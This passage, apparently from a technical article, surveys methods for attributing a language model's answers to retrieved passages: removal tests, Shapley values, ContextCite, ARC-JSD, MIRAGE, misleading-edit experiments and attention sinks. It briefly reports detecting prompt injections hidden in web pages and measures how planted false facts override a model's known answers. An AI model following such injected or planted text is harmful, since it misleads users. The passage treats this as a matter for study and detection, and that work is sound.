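|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Policy page only | 0.94 |
| List of questions only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either page alone lowers the probability of "30 days" by 0.01 and its log-probability by about 0.01. Removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.25, which cuts the probability by about 90%. An auditor who removes only one page at a time can correctly conclude that the assistant will still say "30 days" if the shop deletes one of them, but would be wrong to conclude that the assistant doesn't depend on the shop's pages.

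In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often real documents cause this problem. They took questions about long reports, papers and slide decks and searched each document for other copies of the facts needed to answer them. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a copy outside the passages listed as evidence. Among questions about financial reports, 14 out of 26 did. One question was about the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and in another chart and sentence on page 34.

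Yuan and colleagues then covered the listed evidence with a gray box (or, for a model that reads only text, replaced it with a marker) and asked four models the same questions again. When a copy remained elsewhere in the input, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the correct answers, a test that removed only the listed evidence would have missed a real dependence on the fact. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model) and every question had a copy by design, but the effect was large in all four models.

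One remedy is to remove all the copies together, which requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues built a detector in which a model checks whether each candidate passage establishes the same fact. It found only about half of the pages with copies. Removing what it found still closed 78% of the gap between covering the listed evidence and covering every known copy, in the three models where they could compare the two. They point out that removing all the copies shows that the answer depends on the fact, but no combination of removals can show which copy the model read.

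### Dividing the credit

Another response to duplicates is to divide the credit between them. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a group's winnings among its members, and several research groups have applied it to documents. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time and noting how much each one raises the probability of the answer. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the passages could arrive:

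φ(s) = average over all orders of [v(passages before s, and s) − v(passages before s)],

where v is the probability of the answer given only those passages. In the shop, whichever page comes first raises the probability by 0.84 and the other adds 0.01. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (0.84 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.425.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains three of them in terms of documents: the shares add up to the total effect, documents that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a document that never adds anything gets zero. An auditor who sees a share of 0.425 for each of the two pages therefore knows that together they raise the probability by 0.85.

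An auditor can't tell from Shapley values alone whether the pages are duplicates. Suppose each page gave half of the evidence, so that the probability was 0.10 with neither page, 0.525 with either one and 0.95 with both. The Shapley values would again be 0.425 each. Leave-one-out scores would distinguish the two cases, because deleting one page would lower the probability by 0.425 here but by only 0.01 if the pages were duplicates. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly proves that two AI models that always respond identically each get a Shapley value of one half, although either could be dropped without loss.

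Equal shares also don't show that the model read both pages, since the four probabilities in the table could be the same if one page was an unused backup. With only two documents, an auditor should ask for the four probabilities, which contain all the information in either score.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because they need a run for every possible subset of the passages, which is 64 runs for six documents and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) defines Shapley values for each retrieved document and each output token, which are feasible to compute when there are only a few documents. For longer lists, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) estimates the values by random sampling. It also compares them with leave-one-out scores and gives an example of leave-one-out failing on redundant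 passages.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed by redefining the value that is divided among the passages. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the weighted sum of the best rating for each point, which makes the exact Shapley values easy to calculate. This may be a fair way to pay publishers whose pages support an answer. But the ratings measure only support, and they would be the same if the answering model had written the same answer from memory.

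### Predicting removals from a random sample

ContextCite estimates the effects of removal from a limited number of runs, however long the context is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They draw a random subset of the sentences in the context, including each sentence with probability one half.
2. They run the model on that subset and record the probability *p* of the original answer.
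3. After 32 to 256 such runs, they fit a simple formula that predicts *p* from the list of included sentences.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was included and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left-hand side stretches probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, onto a scale without limits, and this makes a sum of weights a more sensible prediction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. That suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and it is the reason 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences.

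The formula assumes that each sentence has its own separate effect. This was nearly true in an example about the weather in Antarctica, where two sentences mattered and removing both had about the same effect as the two separate removals added together. Duplicates break the assumption, because a sum of weights can't represent the fact that either copy is enough on its own. If we fit the formula to the four probabilities from the shop example (without LASSO's penalty), each page gets a weight of about 2.6, which correctly marks both as important. But the formula then predicts a probability of 0.83 with one page and 0.27 with neither, when the true values are 0.94 and 0.10.

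More copies of a fact make each one look less important, because a copy makes a difference only in runs that exclude all the others. With two copies, that is half of the runs, and with four it is an eighth. Yuan and colleagues observed this when they ran ContextCite on their documents with 128 random subsets. When the fact had a copy, the passage listed as evidence scored about a third as high as such passages did otherwise. Its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so someone who checked only the five highest-scoring passages would usually have missed it.

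ContextCite does better when a single passage is responsible for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document to control the model's answer. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is probably an easy case for any removal method, since nothing else in the context or the model's memory would have produced the attacker's answer.

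### Two ways to grade a score

To compare ContextCite with other methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures that have since become common. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the fall in the answer's log-probability when an investigator removes the *k* passages with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without the k highest-scoring passages).

A larger drop means the method found passages that mattered more. The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, comes from research on training data and tests predictions about many removals. An investigator draws random subsets of the passages and predicts the effect of each subset by adding up the scores of its passages. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. It equals 1 if the sums put the subsets in the right order and is near 0 if they do no better than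 chance.

The two measures can favor different rankings. Suppose the shop's context also includes a page about delivery times, and removing it lowers the probability of "30 days" from 0.95 to 0.92, perhaps because it mentions days. Leave-one-out ranks this page first, ahead of both pages that contain the rule. It also gets the best possible top-1 drop, about 0.03, because it always ranks the most damaging single removal first. A method that ranked the two rule pages first would have a top-1 drop of only 0.01 but a top-2 drop of more than 2. A small *k* therefore favors leave-one-out in the cases where it is most misleading.

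The LDS depends on how the scores order the subsets, not on the size of the scores. With only the two rule pages in the context, scores of 0.01 each and 0.425 each put the four subsets in the same correct order, so both give a perfect LDS of 1. In tests on two small models and three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and the other simple methods on both measures. A good result on these measures does not necessarily show that a method is right, because the measures themselves rely on removing parts of the context.

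### Using more of what the model computes

Leave-one-out looks only at the probabilities of the words the model actually wrote. An investigator with fuller access can look at the whole list of probabilities over the vocabulary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, do this with a method called ARC-JSD. They remove one sentence at a time, as in leave-one-out, and at each position in the answer they compare the model's probabilities with and without the sentence. For two lists of probabilities P and Q, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

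JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over all tokens *t* of P(t) × log₂(P(t) / M(t)). The divergence is 0 bits if P and Q are identical and 1 bit if they have no possible token in common. A sentence's score is the sum of the divergences over all tokens of the answer.

In one example, the model answered, "A mosquito has two wings." ARC-JSD gave the highest score to a source sentence that mentioned "a pair of wings", and the largest contribution to that score came from the answer's token "two". These token-level contributions show which part of the answer was sensitive to the source, which a single score for the sentence would not.

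ARC-JSD needs *n* + 1 runs, the same as leave-one-out. Li and colleagues report that it was up to three times faster than ContextCite with 256 runs. They also report that it was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the methods they compared it with at picking the sentence that the dataset lists as evidence for the answer. This measure tests support, so ARC-JSD would also get credit for picking a listed sentence that only slightly influenced an answer the model already knew.

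The divergence also doesn't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely. Both kinds of sentence can get equally high scores, while leave-one-out would give a negative score to one that made the answer less likely. An auditor who wants to know what produced an answer should therefore check the direction of the change.

Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the system should report that the answer used no passage. The shop example shows why this is unsafe. If "30 days" were a single token with one alternative, removing either page alone would give a divergence of about 0.0003 bits, far below the threshold, but removing both would give 0.62 bits. The system would report that it had used no passage, even though the answer depended almost entirely on its documents.

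*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, a method that avoids removing passages one by one. MIRAGE first compares the model's probabilities at each position in the answer with all the documents and with none, and selects the tokens where the difference (measured by KL divergence) is unusually large. For each selected token, it then finds the token the model would have preferred without the documents. Suppose the model wrote "30" but would otherwise have written "14". MIRAGE calculates how sensitive the gap p("30") − p("14") is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word of the documents. A backward pass through the network computes this sensitivity, called a gradient, for every word at once. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the words to which the gap is most sensitive.

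A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but deleting a passage is a large change. When the model is almost certain of an answer, slightly changing a word may barely affect the answer's probability, even if removing the word would change the answer. The selection step is also weak because if the model would have written "30" without any documents, the token never counts as sensitive and MIRAGE doesn't look for a source.

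Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on short answers in five languages, where people had judged whether each document supported the answer. Its citations matched their judgments 83.4% of the time, and 86.7% after its threshold was adjusted on 142 labeled examples. These judgments also measure support, not whether the model used the document. In response to a question about library alarms, the model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and it cited a document that actually explained how to stop an alarm that had already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model may well have misread the document, in which case the document contributed to the false claim and MIRAGE missed it. Removing the document and rescoring the sentence would have helped to settle the question.

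The costs and requirements of these methods differ considerably:

| Method | Runs for *n* passages | Runs for 94 sentences | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 95 | Probability of a given answer |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | 32 to 256 | Probability of a given answer |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 2 × 10²⁸ | Probability of a given answer |
| ARC-JSD | n + 1 | 95 | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary |
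| MIRAGE | 2, and a backward pass for each selected token | the same | The model's weights |

Contexts in MuSiQue, one of the datasets Li and colleagues used in their tests, average 94 sentences. At that length, ContextCite's 32-run version needs the least computation of the removal methods, but Li and colleagues found it less accurate than ARC-JSD. MIRAGE needs few runs, but it uses backward passes, which take more computation than ordinary runs. Li and colleagues estimate that MIRAGE needs just over four times as much computation as ARC-JSD.

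### Changing the fact instead of removing it

When the model already knows the answer, removing a passage reveals little, but editing it can still have a visible effect. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on fifteen systems, using three sets of general-knowledge questions, with further tests on medical exams in English and Chinese.

They first asked each system every question without any documents. They then supplied passages in which they had changed one statement to support a particular wrong answer of the same type as the right one. In one case a model answered "Tomb Raider" without documents, and the edited passage pointed to "Uncharted". The main result is the misleading rate:

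misleading rate = (answers that give the planted answer and not the right one) / (questions the system answered correctly without documents).

Counting only questions that the system could already answer excludes errors it would have made anyway. It also selects cases where removing the original passage would probably have changed nothing. If the system gives the planted answer in these cases, this shows that the text can override an answer the system could give on its own.

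Each system worked under two sets of instructions. The strict version made the documents the primary source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft version told the system to prefer its own knowledge if the documents contradicted well-known facts. The planted answer also appeared near the beginning, middle or end of the passage. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average misleading rates over the three positions were:

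| Type of system | Strict instructions | Soft instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial and other API models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The strict instructions raised the rate for every system, by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average depending on the dataset. In the "Tomb Raider" case, the same model with the same edited passage kept the right answer under soft instructions and switched to "Uncharted" under strict ones. The rate also varied with the planted answer's position. Under strict instructions on TriviaQA, it averaged 37.0% with the answer at the end of the passage and 30.3% with it in the middle. If an auditor edits a page and the model's answer doesn't change to match, that result therefore applies only to the system prompt and layout tested,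 and a different prompt could reverse it.

To check how often models give the planted answer by accident, Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran a control on 500 questions with two small open models. The models gave the planted answer in 0.0–0.3% of cases with the original passages and 50.5–64.5% with the edited ones, which is strong evidence that the edits caused the change. However, when people checked 1,000 edits, 88.1% met all the criteria, which included supporting the planted answer and reading fluently. Some failures to follow an edit could therefore be due to a flawed edit.

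The misleading rates seem low compared with the results of Abbas and colleagues, whose models seldom kept the original value after an edit. Much of the gap is probably because Abbas and colleagues changed the fact everywhere in the passages and didn't limit the count to facts the model already knew, so memory had less chance to influence the answers. How far a model follows its documents depends heavily on which questions the experiment uses.

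### Are these fair tests?

Deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, or a numbered list without its second item. The model may then be reacting to the damage instead of the missing information. Researchers can check for this by doing similar damage elsewhere. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines of the same total area, only 3.7–10.1% of the answers changed, far fewer than when they covered every copy of the needed fact. The problem is more serious for ContextCite, because its typical run leaves out half of the context. Its scores therefore average over damaged documents that no customer's question would produce. Leave-one-out stays much closer to the real context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that an investigator could also replace the missing text with a placeholder, but a placeholder is unusual input too.

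Brink and colleagues raised a different concern about editing a passage: the edit can create a conflict with the model's memory that was absent when the model produced its original answer. This matters little to someone who is about to correct a policy page and wants to know whether the assistant's answers will follow the correction, because an edit tests exactly that. But someone investigating an answer from last week learns only that the page was able to control the answer. Choosing facts that the model doesn't know avoids the conflict, but in those cases removing the passage would have worked just as well.

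The probability of "30 days" can also fall, say from 0.95 to 0.60, while it remains the model's most probable answer. If the system samples tokens according to their probabilities, four in ten customers would then get a different reply, but that reply could be "thirty days". If the policy page writes the number in digits and the list of questions spells it out, removing the policy page may sharply lower the probability of "30 days" while the model still gives the same deadline. Over a long answer, many small changes in wording can add up to a large drop in probability.

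One way around this is to generate a new answer and compare its meaning with the old one, though this is less sensitive than comparing probabilities. Another is to score only the token that carries the disputed fact. Abbas and colleagues compared how well several scores separated claims taken from the passages from claims that came from memory. The change in the disputed token's probability when the context was removed had an average AUC of 0.79. The same comparison over the whole sentence scored 0.67 to 0.70, and methods that remove one passage at a time, including leave-one-out, scored 0.59 to 0.67. Using the Jensen-Shannon divergence at the disputed token instead made no significant difference. An auditor using this approach has to know which token is in dispute, which is easy for a date but much harder for a paraphrased paragraph.

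## Does attention to a passage show that the passage was used?

Removing passages cannot show which of two copies of a fact a model used. Attention weights seem to show this, because information can get from a document to the answer only through attention. The weights also come from the run that produced the answer, so an investigator needs no second run. Suppose that just before a model writes "30", one of its attention heads puts 40% of its attention on the shop's policy page and 1% on the list of frequently asked questions. This suggests that the number came from the policy page, but does not prove it.

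Attention to a passage is not enough to show that the model used it. What a head takes from a token depends on the token's value vector as well as its attention weight, and by the later layers a token's representation may contain information from other parts of the context.

### What a head takes from a token

From each token's hidden state, an attention head computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score of an earlier token *j* comes from matching its key against the query of the current token *i*:

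score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the lists and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Softmax, the ratio of exponentials given earlier, turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ.

The model multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the current token's hidden state.

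Token *j* therefore contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ, whose size is the weight times the length (norm) of the value vector, αᵢⱼ‖vⱼ‖. Keys and values come from separate matrices, so a token can match the query well and still contribute little. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 4 contributes twice as much as one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a 2020 proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues to account for the size of these vectors.

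Value-weighted attention is a better measure than the attention weight alone, but it still measures only how much a token added to one head's output. Two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

### When the content has already moved

In the first layer, a token's hidden state contains little besides the token and its position. Each layer after that mixes in information from earlier tokens. By the middle of the network, the hidden state of the last word in a customer's question may contain the refund deadline stated a page earlier.

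Suppose that in layer 10, a head at the last word of the question puts 80% of its attention on the "30" in the policy page. In layer 20, a head at the position where the answer forms puts 90% of its attention on that last word and 2% on the "30" itself. The product of the weights along the indirect route is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times the direct weight. Someone who looked only at layer 20 would miss this route and conclude that the model used the question but not the policy.

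A model can also attend heavily to a passage without using the passage's own content. If the system prompt tells the model to give deadlines in working days, the model's representations of the policy page's tokens can include information from that instruction, because the page comes after it. Attention to the page might then transfer the instruction, either along with the page's own content or instead of it.

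*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares this mixing to stirring dollops of paint until they become one color. The comparison comes from research on graph neural networks, where information spreads between linked nodes. In those networks, the mathematical limit on how strongly one node can influence another is a sum over the routes between them, and a direct link is only one term in that sum. Mixing in a language model is never complete, because each layer adds to a token's hidden state instead of replacing it, so the token keeps part of its own identity.

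We could multiply the attention weights along each route and add the products, as in the example above. This accounts for a passage's indirect influence but ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, which can amplify or erase what attention delivers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about attention weights well before chat assistants existed. In the 2010s, many language systems were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running summary, called the hidden state. Developers often added a single attention layer at the end, which took a weighted average of the hidden states and passed it to a classifier. Researchers commonly showed the weights as colored highlights over the words and treated the brightest words as the reason for the prediction.

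*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which words a model used in classification, question answering and inference tasks. The study ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on removing each word in turn. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For movie reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with removal. For questions about CNN news articles, the averages were 0.20 and 0.16.

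Kendall's τ gives equal weight to every pair of words, including pairs of unimportant words, so it can be low even if attention is highest on the few important words. This probably doesn't fully explain the low values, because gradients and removal agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the text the same. In one negative review, the model's attention was concentrated on the word "waste". They found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave practically the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that if such different weights give the same prediction, neither set can be said to explain it.

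A few months later, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They asked only whether the weights show which inputs matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of how information from those inputs was mixed earlier. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In one type of model that attends to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. Neither removal changed the decision in 84–90% of cases, depending on the dataset. When only one did, it was usually removing the highest-weighted sentence.

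Serrano and Smith suggest that a text often has several sentences that point to the same category, any one of which would be enough, so this is another case of overdetermination. Their other test is less open to this objection. They removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the cases. Attention still usually did better than a random order, and Serrano and Smith conclude that it is a noisy predictor of importance.

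Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the experiment with substitute weights. An average movie review in the data has 179 tokens and the model produces a single number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of 179 weights lead to the same number. Jain and Wallace had also searched for the substitute weights separately for each review, without using the part of the network that normally computes them, so no trained model had produced those weights.

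Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

1. They fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained the model. On two news datasets this barely lowered performance (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so attention there had little to explain in the first place.
2. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. On one medical dataset the attention varied widely between them for one class of patients, which makes the substitute weights look less remarkable.
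3. They trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the weights could not move as far from the original as in Jain and Wallace's search.
4. They gave the weights from various models to a much simpler network that processes each word on its own, and measured how well it learned the task.

The simple network's F1 scores in the last test are below. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

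| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the substitutes on three of the four datasets. The exception was the anemia records, where a few words are enough to decide most cases and the substitute weights stayed closer to the originals.

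These results are compatible because they concern different claims. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction need not depend on the word that attention highlights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention isn't arbitrary, because it tends to fall on words that help to predict the right label. But being informative about the right label is closer to support than to dependence, since a model can attend to the most relevant sentence in a document and still get its answer from memory. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that earlier work had largely left open whether high attention on certain words leads the model to its prediction.

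A comparison in Jain and Wallace suggests that part of the problem is mixing, where a word's hidden state also contains information about other words. They tested networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer, so that each hidden state contained only its own word. In the classification tasks, agreement between attention and gradients rose from 0.08–0.47 to 0.65–0.81. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that training a recurrent network to keep its hidden states close to the original words made attention a more faithful guide to which words the network used. Large language models, by contrast, mix information between tokens in every layer.

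Attention might be a better indicator of use in retrieval than in other tasks. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a later evaluation in which attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two texts, such as a question and a document, but not on tasks with one. Jain and Wallace's results don't fit this pattern, because attention's correlations with other measures were among the lowest on their question-answering tasks. A current model also has hundreds of attention heads across dozens of layers, so "the attention to a passage" could mean any of hundreds of numbers. Averaging them treats every head as equally informative, while learned weightings favor the heads that have proved most predictive.

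### Why the first token gets so much attention

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes a complication that large language models have and the recurrent networks did not. It came up in work on making chatbots run indefinitely. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation this store outgrows the available memory. The obvious remedy is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

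When Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens, it broke down, with a perplexity of 5,158. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered perplexity to 5.40, and replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60. The model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but it hardly mattered which tokens they were.

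Xiao and colleagues found that heads throughout a smaller Llama model, except in the bottom two layers, put much of their attention on the first token, regardless of what that token was. They named such tokens attention sinks and traced them to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Even if nothing in the context is relevant, the head must still put that weight on some token. Training can turn the first token into a sink for all the others because it is the only one they can all attend to.

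The weights then become misleading, as a small example shows. Suppose a context has four tokens, with attention scores of 6 for the sink and 2, 1 and 0 for the others. The exponentials are 403.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 414.5. The sink's value vector has length 0.05, and the other tokens' value vectors each have length 3.

| Token | Score | Weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
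|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (the sink) | 6 | 97.3% | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Second | 2 | 1.78% | 3 | 0.053 |
| Third | 1 | 0.66% | 3 | 0.020 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.24% | 3 | 0.007 |

The first token gets about 55 times as much attention as the second but contributes slightly less to the output.

The same numbers show why deleting the sink does so much damage. Without the first token, the exponentials add up to only 11.1, so the second token's weight jumps from 1.78% to 66.5% and its contribution grows from 0.053 to 2.0. A head that had added almost nothing to the hidden state now adds a lot, and this happens in many heads at once.

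A sink can have a large effect on the output even if its value vector is zero, because it lowers the weights of all the other tokens. If an investigator tests a system prompt by blocking attention to it, and the blocked text includes the first few tokens, the model's output may degrade badly. The investigator could mistake this for proof that the answer depended on the instructions. Replacing the text with neutral filler avoids the problem, as the line breaks did for Xiao and colleagues.

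### A place for nothing, or a place for storage?

Researchers disagree about what attention sinks do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes two accounts. In the first, a sink is a null position that a head attends to when no token is relevant. In the second, the model stores information at the sink to collect later. Rizwan and colleagues note that both accounts predict the same high attention weights, so an attention map cannot show which is correct.

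Value vectors offer some help, because a null position should have little to pass on. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Needs to Focus* that the entries of the sink's value vector vary much less than those of other tokens. They see the sink as a stabilizer with little influence on other features.

Rizwan and colleagues' own experiment also fits the null account. They trained tiny models (about a million parameters) to find a value hidden in a string of symbols. Models that also had to predict the next symbol at every position put 31.6% of their attention on the first token. Models scored only on the final answer put 4.9% there and found the value equally often. Most positions in these models had no output to produce, so the heads at those positions had no surplus attention to place. However, three runs with next-symbol prediction ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the size of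 the effect is uncertain.

The first token cannot attend to anything after it, so its hidden state cannot store information from the documents that follow. If a model does store information from a document in an attention sink, that sink must come later, perhaps at a punctuation mark after the passage. Attention to such a token could be evidence that the model used the passage, and an investigator who discards all sinks as noise would miss it.

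*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) cites work arguing for a third account, that sinks protect a model from mixing its tokens too much. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a token with a tiny value vector leaves the current hidden state almost unchanged. This account is compatible with the null account and adds a reason why training would favor such a position.

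### Why a system prompt looks more important than it is

The system prompt normally comes first in the context, so adding up the attention it receives includes the sink. Qiu and colleagues (2025), as reported by Rizwan and colleagues, measured a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers. Suppose such a model has a context of 2,000 tokens, of which the first 200 are the system prompt, and spreads the remaining 53.3% evenly. The other 199 tokens of the system prompt would receive about 5.3% of the attention, but an investigator who included the first token would report 52%.

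The inflated figure would be much the same whatever the prompt contained. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed this in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, where later tokens put an average of 56.3% of their attention on the first position. The figure was 56.1% after the researchers erased the first token's content, but 1.7% after they replaced the signal that marks the token as first with the signal for the second position.

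They traced the effect to an interaction between this position signal, the first layer's feed-forward block and a fixed bias in the queries. Other models lack at least one of these parts but still have sinks, so they must produce them another way. When Fu and colleagues fed several models a single repeated word, the sink persisted in GPT-2 but disappeared in Llama 2, which represents positions differently. A correction that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

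Leaving out the first token helps but may not be enough. For Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues had to keep about four initial tokens to restore normal performance, and sinks also form on punctuation, spaces and the special markers that chat software puts around messages. A better check is to replace the system prompt with unrelated text of the same length and format, and measure how much attention that text still receives. The same control helps when two instructions conflict and an investigator wants to know whether attention has shifted from one to the other.

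### Do sinks reveal wrong answers?

Sinks may still contain useful information about an answer. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called SinkProbe to identify hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or that the input does not support. (Rizwan and colleagues gave an unrelated set of measurements the same name.) It works in three steps:

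1. For every token, it computes a sink score in each head, which is the average attention the token receives from the tokens after it.
2. It keeps the highest scores from each head and discards the information about which tokens they belong to.
3. A simple classifier learns from labeled examples to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on seven datasets and four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. It had the best AUC in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, with scores from about 0.76 to 0.90. It usually beat the next-best attention-based detector by less than 2%. They argue that several of the other attention-based detectors also measure sinks, but indirectly.

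The detector uses only attention weights, but its success seems to depend on value vectors. In one model, the middle layers whose sink scores mattered most to the classifier also had unusually large head outputs for wrong answers. Binkowski and colleagues infer that the signal comes from sinks with both high attention and large value vectors, which therefore change the hidden states. The match did not hold in every layer. They describe the evidence as correlational, and nobody has yet shown that changing these sinks would change the answers.

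They also found that the highest-scoring sink was almost always in the prompt, while the lower-ranked sinks, which improved detection, were often in the model's own answer. They point out that a sink in the prompt draws attention to a few tokens but doesn't ensure that the model uses the rest of the prompt. A high share of attention on the prompt is therefore weak evidence that an answer relies on the documents in it.

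SinkProbe was also trained to predict whether an answer is correct, whereas an auditor of a RAG system would want to know whether the answer used the retrieved passage. Its labels came mostly from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer, and several of the datasets contain trivia or arithmetic questions with no documents. If it worked perfectly, SinkProbe would flag a wrong answer that came from a misread passage and clear a right answer that came from memory, even though only the wrong answer depended on the passage.

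### Models with smaller sinks

Developers have begun to remove sinks by changing the attention mechanism itself. In the gated attention of Qiu and colleagues, each head computes a set of numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token and multiplies its output by them:

gated output = gateᵢ × (αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ).

A head with nothing to add can set its gate near zero, so it no longer needs a sink. According to Rizwan and colleagues, adding the gate reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated model also scored 58.8 on a test with 128,000-token contexts, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. Kimi K3, a large open model released in 2026, uses a gate of this kind in some of its layers.

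Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their tiny models, where the gate reduced first-token attention from 31.6% to only 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. The tiny models' gates had an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model, so the tiny models had not learned to close them. Rizwan and colleagues also argue that reducing first-token attention doesn't make a model read its context more evenly. Their data are weak evidence for this claim, though it may be true. They describe the gated model as favoring the end of long inputs more strongly, but on average it found the value almost as often in the first quarter of the input as in the last (35.7% and 35.9%).

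Other designs allow the weights on real tokens to add up to less than 1. GPT-OSS has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, which works like an invisible sink token. Fu and colleagues use a filter called Elastic-Softmax, which subtracts a small amount from each weight and sets any negative result to zero. The amount is initially 1 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, so if a head's attention is spread evenly over the whole context, every weight becomes zero. In the models they trained with this filter, about 60% of weights were zero.

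Such designs correct one error in interpreting attention, because a system prompt no longer receives a high weight just for coming first. The total weight can also become informative, whereas under ordinary softmax it is always 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. If a head in one of these models gives all the documents a combined weight of 0.02 and gives no weight to anything else, it took little from the documents.

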